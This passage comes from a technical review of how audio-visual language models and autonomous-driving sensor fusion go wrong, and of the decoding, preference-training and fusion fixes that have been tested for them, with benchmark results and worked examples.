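In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) looked inside four open audio-visual models and found the same kind of position index that Assouel and colleagues had found for images. The models tracked each speaker by position on the screen and each utterance by its place in the speaking order. To answer "Who said Japan?", a model first finds that "Japan" was, say, the fourth utterance. It then converts "fourth" into a position on the screen and retrieves the animal there.

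Most errors arose when the model converted speaking order to position. Inserting the correct index at that step raised accuracy considerably. The experiments with coloured shapes have no direct equivalent of this step, because an object's colour and shape are in the same place and position can connect them. A voice comes with a time and a face with a position, so the model has to compare the sound with the mouth movements to connect the two.

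The evidence for these steps comes from prompts that gave the models three of the four pairs and asked for the last one, because the models seldom answered correctly without help. A model could find the last animal by elimination, so its internal steps may differ from those it would use to match a voice to a face unaided. The study also doesn't show whether similar voices or faces increase errors as shared colours and shapes do.

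The remedies only partly carry over. Cropping the picture to one face removes the others, but the model must still decide whether the voice belongs to that face. Jung and colleagues instead used a separate program to detect who was speaking and drew a box around that person in the video. The boxes helped Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 without any training. After fewer than 300 steps of fine-tuning on videos with boxes, accuracy on conversation tests improved by 9.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 7.9% for video-SALMONN2+ and 3.5% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. But if the detector picks the wrong person, the box will mislead the model.

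Specialised systems can make the matching rule explicit. *DAVE* (2026) describes one that separates two overlapping voices and assigns each to a speaker by a weighted vote. The voice's similarity to the speaker's surrounding speech has a weight of 3.0, and three measures of how well the lips fit the sound have weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7. The lip weights add up to 3.2, so the lip measures can override the voice similarity only if all three strongly favour a different speaker. An engineer can see which evidence decided a match, which is much harder in a large language model.

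### Sounds given to the wrong source

A sound-source localiser is a network that marks the part of an image a sound comes from. It usually converts the sound into a list of numbers and each region of the image into its own list, then marks the regions whose lists are most similar to the sound's. If a dog and a cat are both in view and the sound is a bark, it should mark the dog.

Many localisers make too little use of the sound. *A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio* (2024) tested them with silence, noise and sounds from objects outside the picture, and found that many leading models didn't adjust their predictions properly. In *Learning from Silence and Noise for Visual Sound Source Localization*, Juanola, Morais and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual test videos hide this flaw. Most show one large object near the centre that is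 making the sound, so a localiser can score well by marking that object whatever the audio.

Juanola and colleagues trained a localiser called SSL-SaN on ordinary sounds, silence and random noise, and penalised it for marking anything during the silence and noise. To measure the effect, they took the highest similarity between each sound and any part of the image. They then calculated:

separability = lower quartile for matching sounds − upper quartile for non-matching sounds

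A positive value means at least three quarters of the matching sounds score higher than at least three quarters of the non-matching ones. On videos where one object usually dominates, SSL-SaN scored 0.097. SSL-TIE, an earlier localiser also trained without human labels, scored 0.061.

On artificial images with several objects, SSL-SaN scored −0.033 and SSL-TIE −0.060. Of the nine localisers compared, only ACL scored above zero, at 0.072, and it relies on an image-segmentation model trained with human labels. The others would often give a non-matching sound a higher score than a matching one, so no single threshold could reliably determine when they should mark nothing.

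Training SSL-SaN with silence and noise also made it better at locating sounds whose source was visible. But examples with silence or noise directly teach a localiser only when it should mark nothing. To learn whether the dog or the cat made a sound, it also needs examples in which both are visible and only one is heard.

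## What makes an audio-visual model answer from the right sense?

Suppose a video shows a cello while a trumpet plays on the soundtrack. A model that answers "no" to "Is there a cello sound?" has answered from the sense named in the question. Answering "no" to "Do the picture and sound match?" requires a different ability, detecting that the inputs disagree. Mentioning the disagreement without being asked requires a third. Most remedies researchers have tested train only the first ability, and gains in one ability carry over unevenly to the others.

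Two older methods are meant to make a network use all its inputs. Modality dropout removes one input from some training examples. AV-HuBERT was trained this way to make it rely on the speaker's lips. Gradient balancing slows the updates to whichever part of the network is learning faster, so that the other part can catch up while there are still errors to learn from.

Neither method teaches a model which input to use for a given question. Ma and Lin point out that a missing input doesn't contradict the one that remains. A model could learn to use the sound when the screen is black and still follow the picture whenever there is one. Gradient balancing has a similar limit, since it changes how fast the network learns from each input, but the picture and sound still agree.

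### Amplifying what one sense contributes

Contrastive decoding adjusts a language model's scores for candidate words before they become probabilities, without retraining the model. It runs the model once with the full input and once with a modality removed or distorted, then calculates:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the modality − α × score without it

A larger α amplifies the difference more. Suppose someone asks what can be heard in the street scene with the dog and the siren. The first three rows of the table contain invented scores for two candidate words, and the last three show the results with α set to 1.

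| | "barking" | "siren" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 5 | 4 |
| Picture only | 5 | 1 |
| Sound only | 1 | 4 |
| Amplify the sound | 2×5 − 5 = 5 | 2×4 − 1 = 7 |
| Amplify the picture | 2×5 − 1 = 9 | 2×4 − 4 = 4 |
| Amplify both | 3×5 − 5 − 1 = 9 | 3×4 − 1 − 4 = 7 |

Between "barking" and "siren", ordinary decoding gives "barking" a probability of 73%. Removing the sound lowers the score for "siren" by three points and doesn't affect "barking", so amplifying the sound puts "siren" ahead at 88%. Amplifying the picture makes the error worse, and amplifying both doesn't correct it. The method therefore has to amplify the modality that the question is about.

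Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, found the same problem in practice. With a version that contrasted equally against all the reduced inputs, VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy on AVHBench's questions about the sounds of visible objects fell from 75.7% to 66.0%.

Modality-Adaptive Decoding (MAD) first prompts the model to identify whether the question needs audio, video or both. It then uses the probabilities of those three answers as weights. For a question about whether seagulls were audible, the weights were 0.53 for audio, 0.22 for video and 0.25 for both.

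MAD then runs the model with picture and sound, sound only, picture only, and the question alone. With the seagull weights and the strength that Chung and colleagues chose, it multiplies the four sets of scores by 3.25, 1.70, 0.93 and −1.88 and adds them up. The sound-only scores count nearly twice as much as the picture-only scores. The negative multiplier lowers the scores of words that the question suggests on its own.

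MAD's gains may come more from the four runs than from the self-assessed weights. On the CMM benchmark, MAD raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.3%, but the same calculation with three equal weights reached 79.4%. Deng and colleagues found that the weights mattered more for Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench's sound questions, where equal weights gave 75.9%, barely above the 75.7% of ordinary decoding, while MAD gave 79.4%.

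### Checking whether the senses conflict

MAD's weights depend on which inputs are needed to answer the question, so they don't show whether the picture and sound conflict. Combining the two can help or harm. Of the CMM questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly from each input alone, it got 4.5% wrong when it had both. Of those it got wrong from each input alone, it got 8.7% right with both. A decoder that always discounted the combined input would lose those correct answers.

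Deng and colleagues' Conflict-Aware Decoding (CAD) starts from MAD's weights and calculates a conflict score:

C = relevance balance × ½ × (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ measures how much the sound-only and picture-only predictions differ. D₂ measures how much the prediction from the combined input differs from a weighted mix of those two predictions. Both measures range from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. The relevance balance is close to 1 if the question needs both senses equally and falls towards 0 if it needs only one.

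If C is at least 0.05, CAD compares the answers from the combined input, the picture alone and the sound alone. If all three agree, it keeps MAD's weights. If the combined input and the picture both give "yes" to a question about barking but the sound gives "no", CAD estimates the reliability of each single-sense answer by multiplying that sense's relevance by the answer's lead over the runner-up. If the sound's answer scores higher than the picture's, CAD moves weight from the combined input to the single-sense inputs. Otherwise it keeps MAD's weights.

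The table shows accuracy on AVHBench's questions about the sounds of visible objects, all from Deng and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | MAD | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV | 75.6% | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| OmniVinci | 74.5% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 74.3% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 75.7% | 79.4% | 83.2% |

The gains are consistent but might be smaller on new material, because both teams tuned settings by hand, and Chung and colleagues chose MAD's strength using 100 examples from each dataset.

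Both methods need four runs of the model for every token, plus one to set the weights. Chung and colleagues measured 6.7 seconds per token for MAD on Qwen2.5-Omni. At that rate, a 100-token description would take about 11 minutes. They compared this speed only with other contrastive methods, so the slowdown relative to ordinary decoding is unknown.

Suppressing a false sound also doesn't guarantee that the model will report the real one. In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, a motorcycle stands with its engine off while someone mows grass nearby. With ordinary decoding, Qwen2.5-Omni described a revving engine. With MAD, it left out the engine but answered that it couldn't identify the sound.

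CAD detects disagreement, at least roughly. Its conflict score averaged 0.100 for Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answers on CMM and 0.033 for its correct ones. But CAD uses the score only to adjust the answer and doesn't tell the user that the picture and sound conflicted.

### Training on better and worse responses

Preference training changes the model's weights, so the finished model needs only one run per token. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. For each pair, the loss is:

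loss = −log σ(β × (g⁺ − g⁻))

Here g⁺ is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred response above its value in a frozen copy of the original model, and g⁻ is the same for the rejected response. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the model increasingly favours the preferred response.

Neither a reward for correct answers nor direct preference optimization (DPO) is enough to make a model use the sound, because the model can usually get the same response from the picture.

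In *OmniDPO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added pairs in which the response stays the same and the input changes. The model learns to give a good answer a higher probability when the soundtrack is clean than when random noise covers it, and likewise for the video. They also used ordinary text pairs, for which a vision-language model wrote the preferred answer from the video and a description of its sound, and the rejected answer from the video alone.

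On AVHBench's sound questions, OmniDPO raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 67.6% to 77.5%. The published figures imply that the rate at which the model reported absent sounds fell from 64% to 40%. Training on the text pairs alone raised accuracy only to 68.7%, while training on the noisy-soundtrack pairs alone raised it to 76.7%.

Baid and colleagues argue that training a model on noisy input does not address the main problem, which is how to choose between a picture and a sound that contradict each other. A bark under static still fits a picture of a dog, so the model can learn to be less confident when the sound is noisy without ever having to make that choice.

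Their method, Audio-Contrastive Preference Optimization (ACPO), builds two kinds of pairs from swapped soundtracks:

- In an attribution pair, the model receives a video of frogs, say, with the sound of a cat, and a request to describe what it hears. The preferred response describes the cat's meow, and the rejected one describes the frogs.
- In a sensitivity pair, the response is always the description of the original clip. The model learns to give it a higher probability with the original soundtrack than with the swapped one.

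Baid and colleagues started with 5,000 clips and used GPT-5 to split each caption into what is visible and what is audible. In VideoLLaMA2, they trained only the adapter that connects the sound encoder to the language model. The table compares their results with those from their reimplementation of OmniDPO. The first two columns of results come from AVHBench's sound questions, with the false reports calculated from the published figures. CIDEr measures how closely a description's wording matches a reference, and higher is better.

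| Training | False reports of absent sounds | Real sounds recognised | Sound descriptions on swapped clips (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 88.5% | 13.1 |
| OmniDPO | 25% | 81.6% | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 23% | 82.8% | 30.6 |

ACPO's advantage is small on yes/no questions and large on descriptions. However, the attribution pairs train the model to describe the sound of swapped clips, which is what the description test measures, so that test favours ACPO.

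The claim that noise misses the problem is therefore too strong. Noise-based training achieved most of the same reduction in false reports, and 40% of the pairs in ACPO's own training mix are OmniDPO-style noise and text pairs. On Qwen2.5-Omni, ACPO raised accuracy on the sound questions only from 66.7% to 69.3%, a much smaller gain than Chen and colleagues report for OmniDPO. However, Chen and colleagues updated all the weights, while Baid and colleagues updated a small set.

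Training on one sense can also harm the other. When Baid and colleagues trained a model only on sensitivity pairs, its accuracy on questions about visible objects fell below its level before that training. Chen and colleagues saw the reverse when they trained only on noisy-video pairs. On one group of CMM questions, the rate at which Qwen2.5-Omni correctly answered that something was absent fell from 90.5% to 66.0%.

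### Labelling swapped clips by the question

Supervised training on swapped clips is simpler than preference training, but it can make a model much less accurate. Baid and colleagues fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2 on captions for swapped clips, without preference pairs. The model's accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions stayed at 74.0%, and its accuracy on questions about visible objects fell from 77.2% to 64.3%.

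Chen, Chakka and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on matching and swapped clips, with separate questions about the picture and the sound (*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, 2025). In Ma and Lin's comparison of published results, this raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions by 8.2 points, so the model had become better at answering from the sense it was asked about. Its accuracy in judging whether picture and sound match didn't change.

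Ma and Lin's method, DMC-Repair, trains on the same four-way grids as their diagnostic test. Each grid takes two clips with different answers and combines each image with each sound. If the question is about sound, each combination gets the answer that fits its sound, and if it is about the image, the answer that fits its image. If the question needs both, the swapped combinations have no known answer, so training uses only the two original clips.

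In a complete grid for a question about sound, only the sound predicts the answer. The image can't predict it because each image appears once with "yes" and once with "no". A mismatch between image and sound can't predict it either, because one mismatched clip has the answer "yes" and the other has "no".

DMC-Repair trains on the answer alone, without any written reasoning. The loss is zero once the right answer's log probability exceeds the wrong one's by 1:

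loss = max(0, 1 − lead of the right answer)

The table applies this to the question "Is there a cello sound?" It uses the invented margins from the earlier example of the Shortcut Index, which is the image's share of the effect on an answer.

| Image and sound | Margin in favour of "yes" | Right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello, cello | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| Cello, trumpet | 1 | No | 2 |
| Trumpet, cello | −1 | Yes | 2 |
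| Trumpet, trumpet | −3 | No | 0 |

All the pressure to change comes from the two swapped combinations. Training on the original clips would leave this model as it is.

Ma and Lin built 6,176 training items from MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, and used them to further train an already fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They tested the model on questions they had set aside, with criteria fixed in advance. On questions about sound, the Shortcut Index fell by 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. Audio-following, the share of conflict items on which the model's written answer fits the sound, rose by 13.7 points from 42.8%, so more than two fifths of those answers still didn't follow the sound after training.

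On questions about the picture, the index moved the other way, towards its ideal value of 1. The model had learned to choose a sense according to the question, rather than favouring sound in general.

### Which part of the grid matters

To find out, Ma and Lin trained other versions with one element of the grid removed. For both these and the full-grid version in this table, they updated only a small set of added weights.

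| Training items | Shortcut Index | Audio-following | Not readable as yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 42.8% | 0.6% |
| Full grid | 0.21 | 61.3% | 8.2% |
| One swap per pair | 0.28 | 45.1% | 18.0% |
| Swaps labelled as mismatches | 0.42 | 33.6% | 36.5% |
| One input removed (modality dropout) | 0.40 | 43.8% | 14.6% |

Modality dropout lowered the index somewhat but hardly changed what the model wrote. The choice of loss mattered much less. On a separate set of questions, training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, achieved 89% of the reduction in the index. This suggests that Baid and colleagues' supervised training failed because of its examples, not because supervised training can't work.

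On about a third of the conflict items, the version trained on mismatch labels said that the picture and sound didn't match instead of answering the question. Ma and Lin count those responses as failures, but a user might prefer them to a bare "no". Training a model to report conflicts can therefore make it worse at answering questions when the picture and sound conflict.

### How far the repair carries over

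The repair also worked on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday sounds that Ma and Lin hadn't used in training. The image's effect on answers about sound fell by 62%, and audio-following rose from 44.4% to 62.5%. Accuracy on the unswapped clips rose from 68.3% to 82.2%. In a different model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, the repair cut the Shortcut Index on music questions by about half.

The AVHBench results are less encouraging than the overall gain suggests. Accuracy on sound questions rose from 61.9% to 67.7%, and then to 73.2% after further reinforcement learning. The gain came from better recognition of real sounds, which rose from 49.1% to 61.7% and then 75.4%. False reports of absent sounds also rose, from about 25% to 26% and then 29%. In this model the repair mostly reduced missed sounds, whereas OmniDPO and ACPO mostly reduced invented ones.

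The starting point was also low compared with other published scores for Qwen2.5-Omni on these questions.

Reinforcement learning couldn't replace the repair. Rewards for describing each input had failed to remove the shortcut, and adding grid items to the training lowered the index by only 0.021. But reinforcement learning after the repair raised audio-following by another nine points and left the index unchanged.

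The repaired model still fails on some conflict items. In one, the soundtrack was an ensemble piece, and the model correctly described a violin melody but then answered from the picture. In another, it described beach sounds, though the beach was only in the image. On AVHBench, it also left its description of the sound empty in more than four out of five responses, because the training had rewarded only the final answer. There is little evidence that DMC-Repair would make a model mention the siren when describing the street scene.

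### Teaching a model to report a mismatch

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to point out problems with a clip's sound, which DMC-Repair deliberately avoids. For a muted clip, the preferred response says that there is no sound, and the rejected one describes the expected sound, such as a crash. For a swapped clip, the preferred response says that the sound doesn't fit. For a shifted clip, it says whether the sound comes early or late. Models without this training got the direction wrong about half the time, even when they detected a shift.

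Their best recipe used 10,000 examples, including some about ordinary videos, and raised average accuracy across the three kinds of edit by 28 points. On clips with original or shifted soundtracks, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. On a separate set of clips for testing synchronisation, it rose from 36.8% to 56.4%, a gain less than half as large.

Training on timing alone barely helped with muted or swapped clips. Detecting a late sound, a missing sound and a wrong sound seem to be separate skills, each needing its own training examples. Sudheer and colleagues found something similar with VideoLLaMA2. Aligning picture and sound more strongly in time changed how often the model answered "yes", but its accuracy in judging whether they matched stayed close to chance.

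All of these tests prompt the model to check the sound, so they don't show whether it would mention a mismatch when asked only what happens in the video.

### Questions that need both senses

A model that learns to ignore one sense might do worse when it needs both. The table shows results on general audio-visual questions, on descriptions of both picture and sound, and on questions about how the two relate.

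| Method | Test | Before | After | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | WorldSense | 23.3% | 25.6% | Chung and colleagues |
| MAD | WorldSense | 25.9% | 25.0% | Deng and colleagues |
| CAD | WorldSense | 25.9% | 28.8% | Deng and colleagues |
| OmniDPO | Joint descriptions (CIDEr) | 18.3 | 16.1 | Baid and colleagues |
| ACPO | Joint descriptions (CIDEr) | 18.3 | 18.4 | Baid and colleagues |
| DMC-Repair | MUSIC-AVQA, both senses | 50.7% | 53.9% | Ma and Lin |
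| Mismatch training | WorldSense | 50.3% | 50.3% | Wen and colleagues |

Only OmniDPO shows a clear loss, but several of these tests could hardly have revealed one. VideoLLaMA2-AV, the model in the MAD and CAD rows, already scored close to chance on WorldSense's multiple-choice questions. Ma and Lin's starting model also scored close to chance on yes/no questions about both senses, and the 95% confidence interval for its change runs from −4.6 to +11.2 points. Wen and colleagues' result is better evidence, because Qwen3-Omni's starting score left room for a drop.

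An average can also hide a shift in what a model describes. Baid and colleagues show a clip of someone handling a packaged sandwich while talking. Before ACPO training, the model described only the picture. Afterward, it reported the speech and the crinkling, but mentioned "crumpling plastic" instead of the sandwich.

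## How does fusion of camera, lidar and radar go wrong?

A driving system combines camera, lidar and radar data to work out, many times a second, where each nearby object is, how fast it is moving and what it is. It makes errors when it matches a reading to the wrong object, misaligns the sensors or relies too much on one of them. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and from recorded drives that researchers altered, so it shows how these systems can fail but not how often they do on the road.

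### What each sensor measures and misses

A camera records colour and fine detail, which a system needs in order to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a single image doesn't record distance, and darkness, glare or a dirty lens can spoil it.

Lidar times the return of laser pulses, so it gives a precise position for every point it hits, by day or night. But it doesn't record colour, it gets few points back from distant objects, and rain, snow and fog scatter its pulses.

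Radar does something similar with radio waves. It also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, and it works in the dark and in most weather. Its resolution is low, so it can miss a small object or detect two neighbouring cars as one.

A system that relied on lidar for everything nearby would miss some traffic cones that its camera had detected. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, checked which sensor had detected each of about 400,000 objects in three collections of recorded drives. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range that designers usually leave to lidar, on the assumption that lidar is better at finding nearby objects and the camera is better at recognising objects.

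### From detections to tracks

A typical hand-built system repeats six steps:

1. It detects objects in each sensor's data.
2. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, from the object's last known position and speed.
3. It applies a gate, a test that rules out pairings of detections and tracks that are too far apart.
4. It associates each remaining detection with a track, or starts a new track.
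5. It updates each track's position and speed from the matched detection.
6. It classifies the object, for example as a car or a pedestrian, often mainly from the camera.

The gate can't use distance in metres alone, because two metres is a large gap for a precise track and a small one for a vague track. Engineers therefore scale the squared distance by the uncertainty:

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ) ≤ threshold

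Here z is the measured position, ẑ is the predicted position, and S is the covariance matrix that describes the combined uncertainty of the two. If the errors ahead and to the side are independent, the formula becomes:

d² = (gap ahead ÷ σ ahead)² + (gap to the side ÷ σ side)²

With two dimensions and bell-curve errors, a threshold of 9.21 accepts 99% of correct matches. A higher threshold accepts more correct matches but also more readings from other objects.

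### How a return joins the wrong track

Suppose a car is following another car, with a third in the lane to the left. The radar has briefly had trouble detecting the lead car, so that car's track has become uncertain. The radar now receives a single return from the third car, 42.6 metres ahead and 2.2 metres to the left.

| | Lead car's track | Neighbour's track |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted position | 40 m ahead, 0 m left | 44 m ahead, 3.5 m left |
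| Combined uncertainty in each direction (σ) | 2 m | 1 m |
| Distance from the return | 3.4 m | 1.9 m |
| Scaled squared distance (d²) | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The return passes both gates. It is much closer in metres to the neighbour's predicted position, but its scaled distance to the lead car's track is smaller because that track is so uncertain. A system that picks the smallest d² assigns the return to the wrong car.

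The update makes this worse. Suppose the radar's error has a variance of 0.5 in each direction. The prediction then accounts for the other 3.5 of the lead car's combined variance of 4, so the standard update moves the track 3.5 ÷ 4, or seven eighths, of the way to the return. The system now places the lead car 42.3 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left, just outside a lane 3.5 metres wide, and might stop braking for it. The track's standard deviation also falls from 1.9 metres to 0.7, so the system treats the wrong position as more certain than the prediction it replaced.

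Adding the logarithm of S's determinant to d² partly fixes this. A very uncertain track spreads its prediction over a wide area, which makes any particular position less likely, and the added term accounts for that. The totals become 5.7 for the lead car and 3.7 for the neighbour, so the return goes to the correct track. Errors can still happen, because a noisy return can land closer to the wrong car.

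### Small errors in time and angle

The gate depends on the sensors' readings being accurately aligned in time and space. A 50-millisecond clock error shifts the measured position of a car crossing at 20 metres per second by 1 metre, and a half-degree mounting error shifts the measured position of an object 60 metres away by about 0.5 metres.

These errors can matter more to a precise tracker than to a less precise one. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the 1-metre shift alone gives a d² of 11.1, so the gate rejects a correct reading. The system may then start a second track for the same car. The half-metre shift gives a d² of 3.0, which is a third of the threshold before any ordinary noise is added.

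Both kinds of error are hard to avoid. Engineers usually measure the alignment between lidar and camera once and then treat it as fixed, but *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) points out that vibration, temperature changes and loose mounting tolerances shift it. According to *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), timing errors arise because sensors run at different rates and because busy computers delay or drop frames. In nuScenes, a widely used set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, the lidar runs at 20 frames per second and the cameras at 12, so an error of 50 milliseconds equals one lidar frame.

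It also matters which sensor has moved. In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) turned either the lidar or the camera by three degrees, in opposite directions so that the misalignment between the two was the same. The four detectors they tested did much worse with the turned lidar but hardly worse with the turned camera. One likely reason is that such detectors usually report positions in the lidar's coordinates, so turning the lidar shifts every position they report. At 100 metres, a two-degree turn shifts a car's reported position sideways by about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

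Software that realigns the sensors while the car drives can add to the problem. Tahiraj and colleagues note that it usually learns to adjust the lidar data to fit the camera. If the camera has moved, the software rotates accurate lidar data to match a misaligned image, and both sensors then give the same wrong position. Their method instead checks the lidar against the car's motion. When the car drives straight ahead, parked cars and buildings should appear to move straight back in the lidar data.

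### Learned fusion in a shared map

Most recent research systems replace some of the hand-written rules with a network that combines sensor data in a bird's-eye view, a grid of the scene seen from above. Separate encoders turn the camera images and lidar points into features, which the system places in the grid. Each cell then holds what the two sensors detected at that spot, and another network finds objects in the combined map.

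Lidar points already have a three-dimensional position, so they are easy to place. For camera images, the system has to estimate depth, and a wrong estimate puts correct features in the wrong cell. Misalignment has the same effect. If the cells are half a metre wide, a 1-metre shift moves an object's camera features two cells away from its lidar features.

The network can also come to depend on lidar, which gives it positions with little processing. *Fusion4CA* (2026) describes excessive reliance on lidar as a problem in most fusion systems of this type.

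*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing one sensor completely. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, out of 100, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction and speed.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 70.3 | 53.6 | 10.7 |
| UniBEV | 68.5 | 65.3 | 42.4 |
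| SB-BEVFusion | 69.7 | 69.6 | 24.4 |

*LiteFusion* (2025) reports a similar drop for BEVFusion, whose score falls from 71.4 to 7.1 without lidar. Detectors built for cameras alone score far higher, so the images contain more information than BEVFusion gets from them.

Part of the collapse comes from unfamiliar input, since standard BEVFusion training always supplies both sensors. Essl and colleagues trained a modified version, SB-BEVFusion, on a mixture of both sensors together, lidar alone and camera alone. This more than doubled the camera-only score. Removing the camera then lowered the score by only 0.1 points, but this also means the camera was adding very little to that score.

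### Damaged sensors are harder than missing ones

A damaged sensor is harder to notice than one that stops working, because it keeps sending data. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair Before You Fuse* that its encoder still produces features of the expected shape, which pass straight into the fusion step. Essl and colleagues also tested their detectors with simulated damage at three levels of severity.

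| Simulated problem | BEVFusion, mild | BEVFusion, severe | SB-BEVFusion, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 63.4 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| Fog | 64.8 | 34.5 | 35.7 |
| Motion blur | 66.9 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 58.4 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 62.8 | 46.8 | 47.1 |

Among the mild problems, spatial misalignment did the most harm, even though neither sensor was damaged. Training with missing sensors helped by only 0.3 to 2.1 points in the severe tests. Modality dropout was similarly limited in audio-visual models.

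Some kinds of sensor damage can reduce accuracy far more than the average suggests. Thai and colleagues tested a detector called Focals Conv-F on 20 kinds of simulated damage to another set of recorded drives, KITTI. Its average precision for cars fell from 85.9 on clean data to a mean of 73.7 across all the damaged versions. It fell to 34.6 in snow, 42.0 in rain and 45.1 in fog, while interference between lidar units barely affected it.

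They then added small modules that correct the camera and lidar features just before fusion, and left the rest of the detector unchanged. The average score rose to 77.0, with no loss on clean data. The score in snow rose to 54.7, still more than a third below the clean score. The modules were trained on simulated damage too, so they may help less with kinds of damage they weren't trained on.

### Late data

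Wang and colleagues tested a detector called CMT with lidar data that was up to half a second old. They had to create the delays themselves because the makers of nuScenes had discarded badly synchronised scenes. The table gives detection scores for all objects and for moving ones.

| Lidar data | On time | 0.25 s late | 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects, no correction | 72.9 | 49.6 | 43.2 |
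| All objects, corrected for the car's own motion | 72.9 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| Moving objects, corrected for the car's own motion | 47.5 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| Moving objects, with AsyncBEV | 47.1 | 46.1 | 43.4 |

Correcting for the car's own motion puts parked cars back in the right place, but it can't account for the movement of other vehicles. AsyncBEV estimates the speed of whatever is in each cell of the map, multiplies it by the delay and shifts the features by that distance. It needs the delay as an input, so it would not fix an undetected clock error.

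Late camera images did much less harm. With images half a second old and no correction, CMT's overall score fell only to 67.5, which again shows how much it depends on lidar.

With lidar data that was half a second old, the uncorrected CMT detector scored 43.2, slightly worse than the 44.7 scored by a version that used cameras alone. UniBEV showed the same pattern, scoring 39.7 with the late lidar data and 42.6 with cameras alone. Adding a second sensor can therefore make detection worse. But correcting CMT for the car's own motion raised its score to 63.3, so correcting the late data worked better than discarding it.

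Half a second is an extreme delay. The loss was smaller at 50 milliseconds, but the uncorrected CMT still scored below the 70.0 that AsyncBEV achieved with data half a second old.

### FusED: crashes in which one sensor was right

None of these tests shows whether a fusion error would cause a crash. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, an older study by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), looked for crashes caused by fusion itself. Their tool, FusED, used a driving simulator to test version 0.8.5 of Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combined a camera and a radar to estimate the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead.

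By default, the software first checked the camera's confidence, except at very low speed with a vehicle close ahead. If the confidence was 50% or lower, it reported no vehicle, whatever the radar had found. Otherwise it looked for a radar reading that matched the camera's estimate and used the best match. If nothing matched, it used the camera's estimate.

In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was too low, so the car didn't slow down. In another, the camera overestimated the distance to the car in front. The radar had a nearly correct reading for that car, but the software made the association error from the worked example and chose the reading for a vehicle in the next lane, because it fitted the camera's estimate. The car braked too slowly and hit the one in front.

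Zhong and colleagues also tested a fusion method from the software company MathWorks, which tracks objects over time. It considered only vehicles already in the car's own lane. When a police car began to cut in, the method ignored an accurate radar reading until it was too late to stop.

To find such cases, FusED generated scenarios on a straight local road and a curved highway, each with six other vehicles. It favoured scenarios in which the car came close to crashing and the combined estimate was wrong while at least one sensor was right. An estimate counted as wrong if it was off by more than 4 metres in distance, 1 metre sideways or 2.5 metres per second in speed. FusED then recombined and altered the best scenarios, usually for ten rounds of 50 simulations.

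A crash in such a scenario might still have another cause, such as a car cutting in too late for any estimate to prevent the collision. Zhong and colleagues therefore reran each crash with a fusion rule that always chose the sensor closer to the truth, changing nothing else. They counted the crash as a fusion error only if it no longer happened. Random delays between the simulator and Openpilot could also have changed the result, so they fixed the timing of the messages. When they replayed 200 scenarios with the original rule, every one ended as it had before.

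| Fusion method | Road | Distinct fusion errors | Avoided with a revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openpilot default | Local | 52 | 43 |
| Openpilot default | Highway | 78 | 67 |
| MathWorks | Local | 26 | 14 |
| MathWorks | Highway | 26 | 13 |

The counts add up to 182 distinct errors, and the revised method avoided 137 (75%) of them. It was the MathWorks method, except that it also considered vehicles moving sideways towards the car's lane. Simply trusting the radar wouldn't have worked as well, because a car that always reacted to the nearest radar reading might never overtake a slow vehicle in the next lane.

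The root-cause check makes this strong evidence that the fusion rules caused the crashes. But FusED searched for failures, so the counts aren't a crash rate. Zhong and colleagues tested the revised method only on crashes they had already found, so it could cause new ones elsewhere. The rule that always picks the better sensor is possible only in a simulator, where the true positions are known.

### FADE: what happens when a sensor develops a fault

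In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) present FADE, a tool that damages a sensor and tests whether fusion can compensate. FusED instead looked for bad fusion when a sensor was right. Their tests of FADE used Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system that processes camera and lidar data separately before combining the results.

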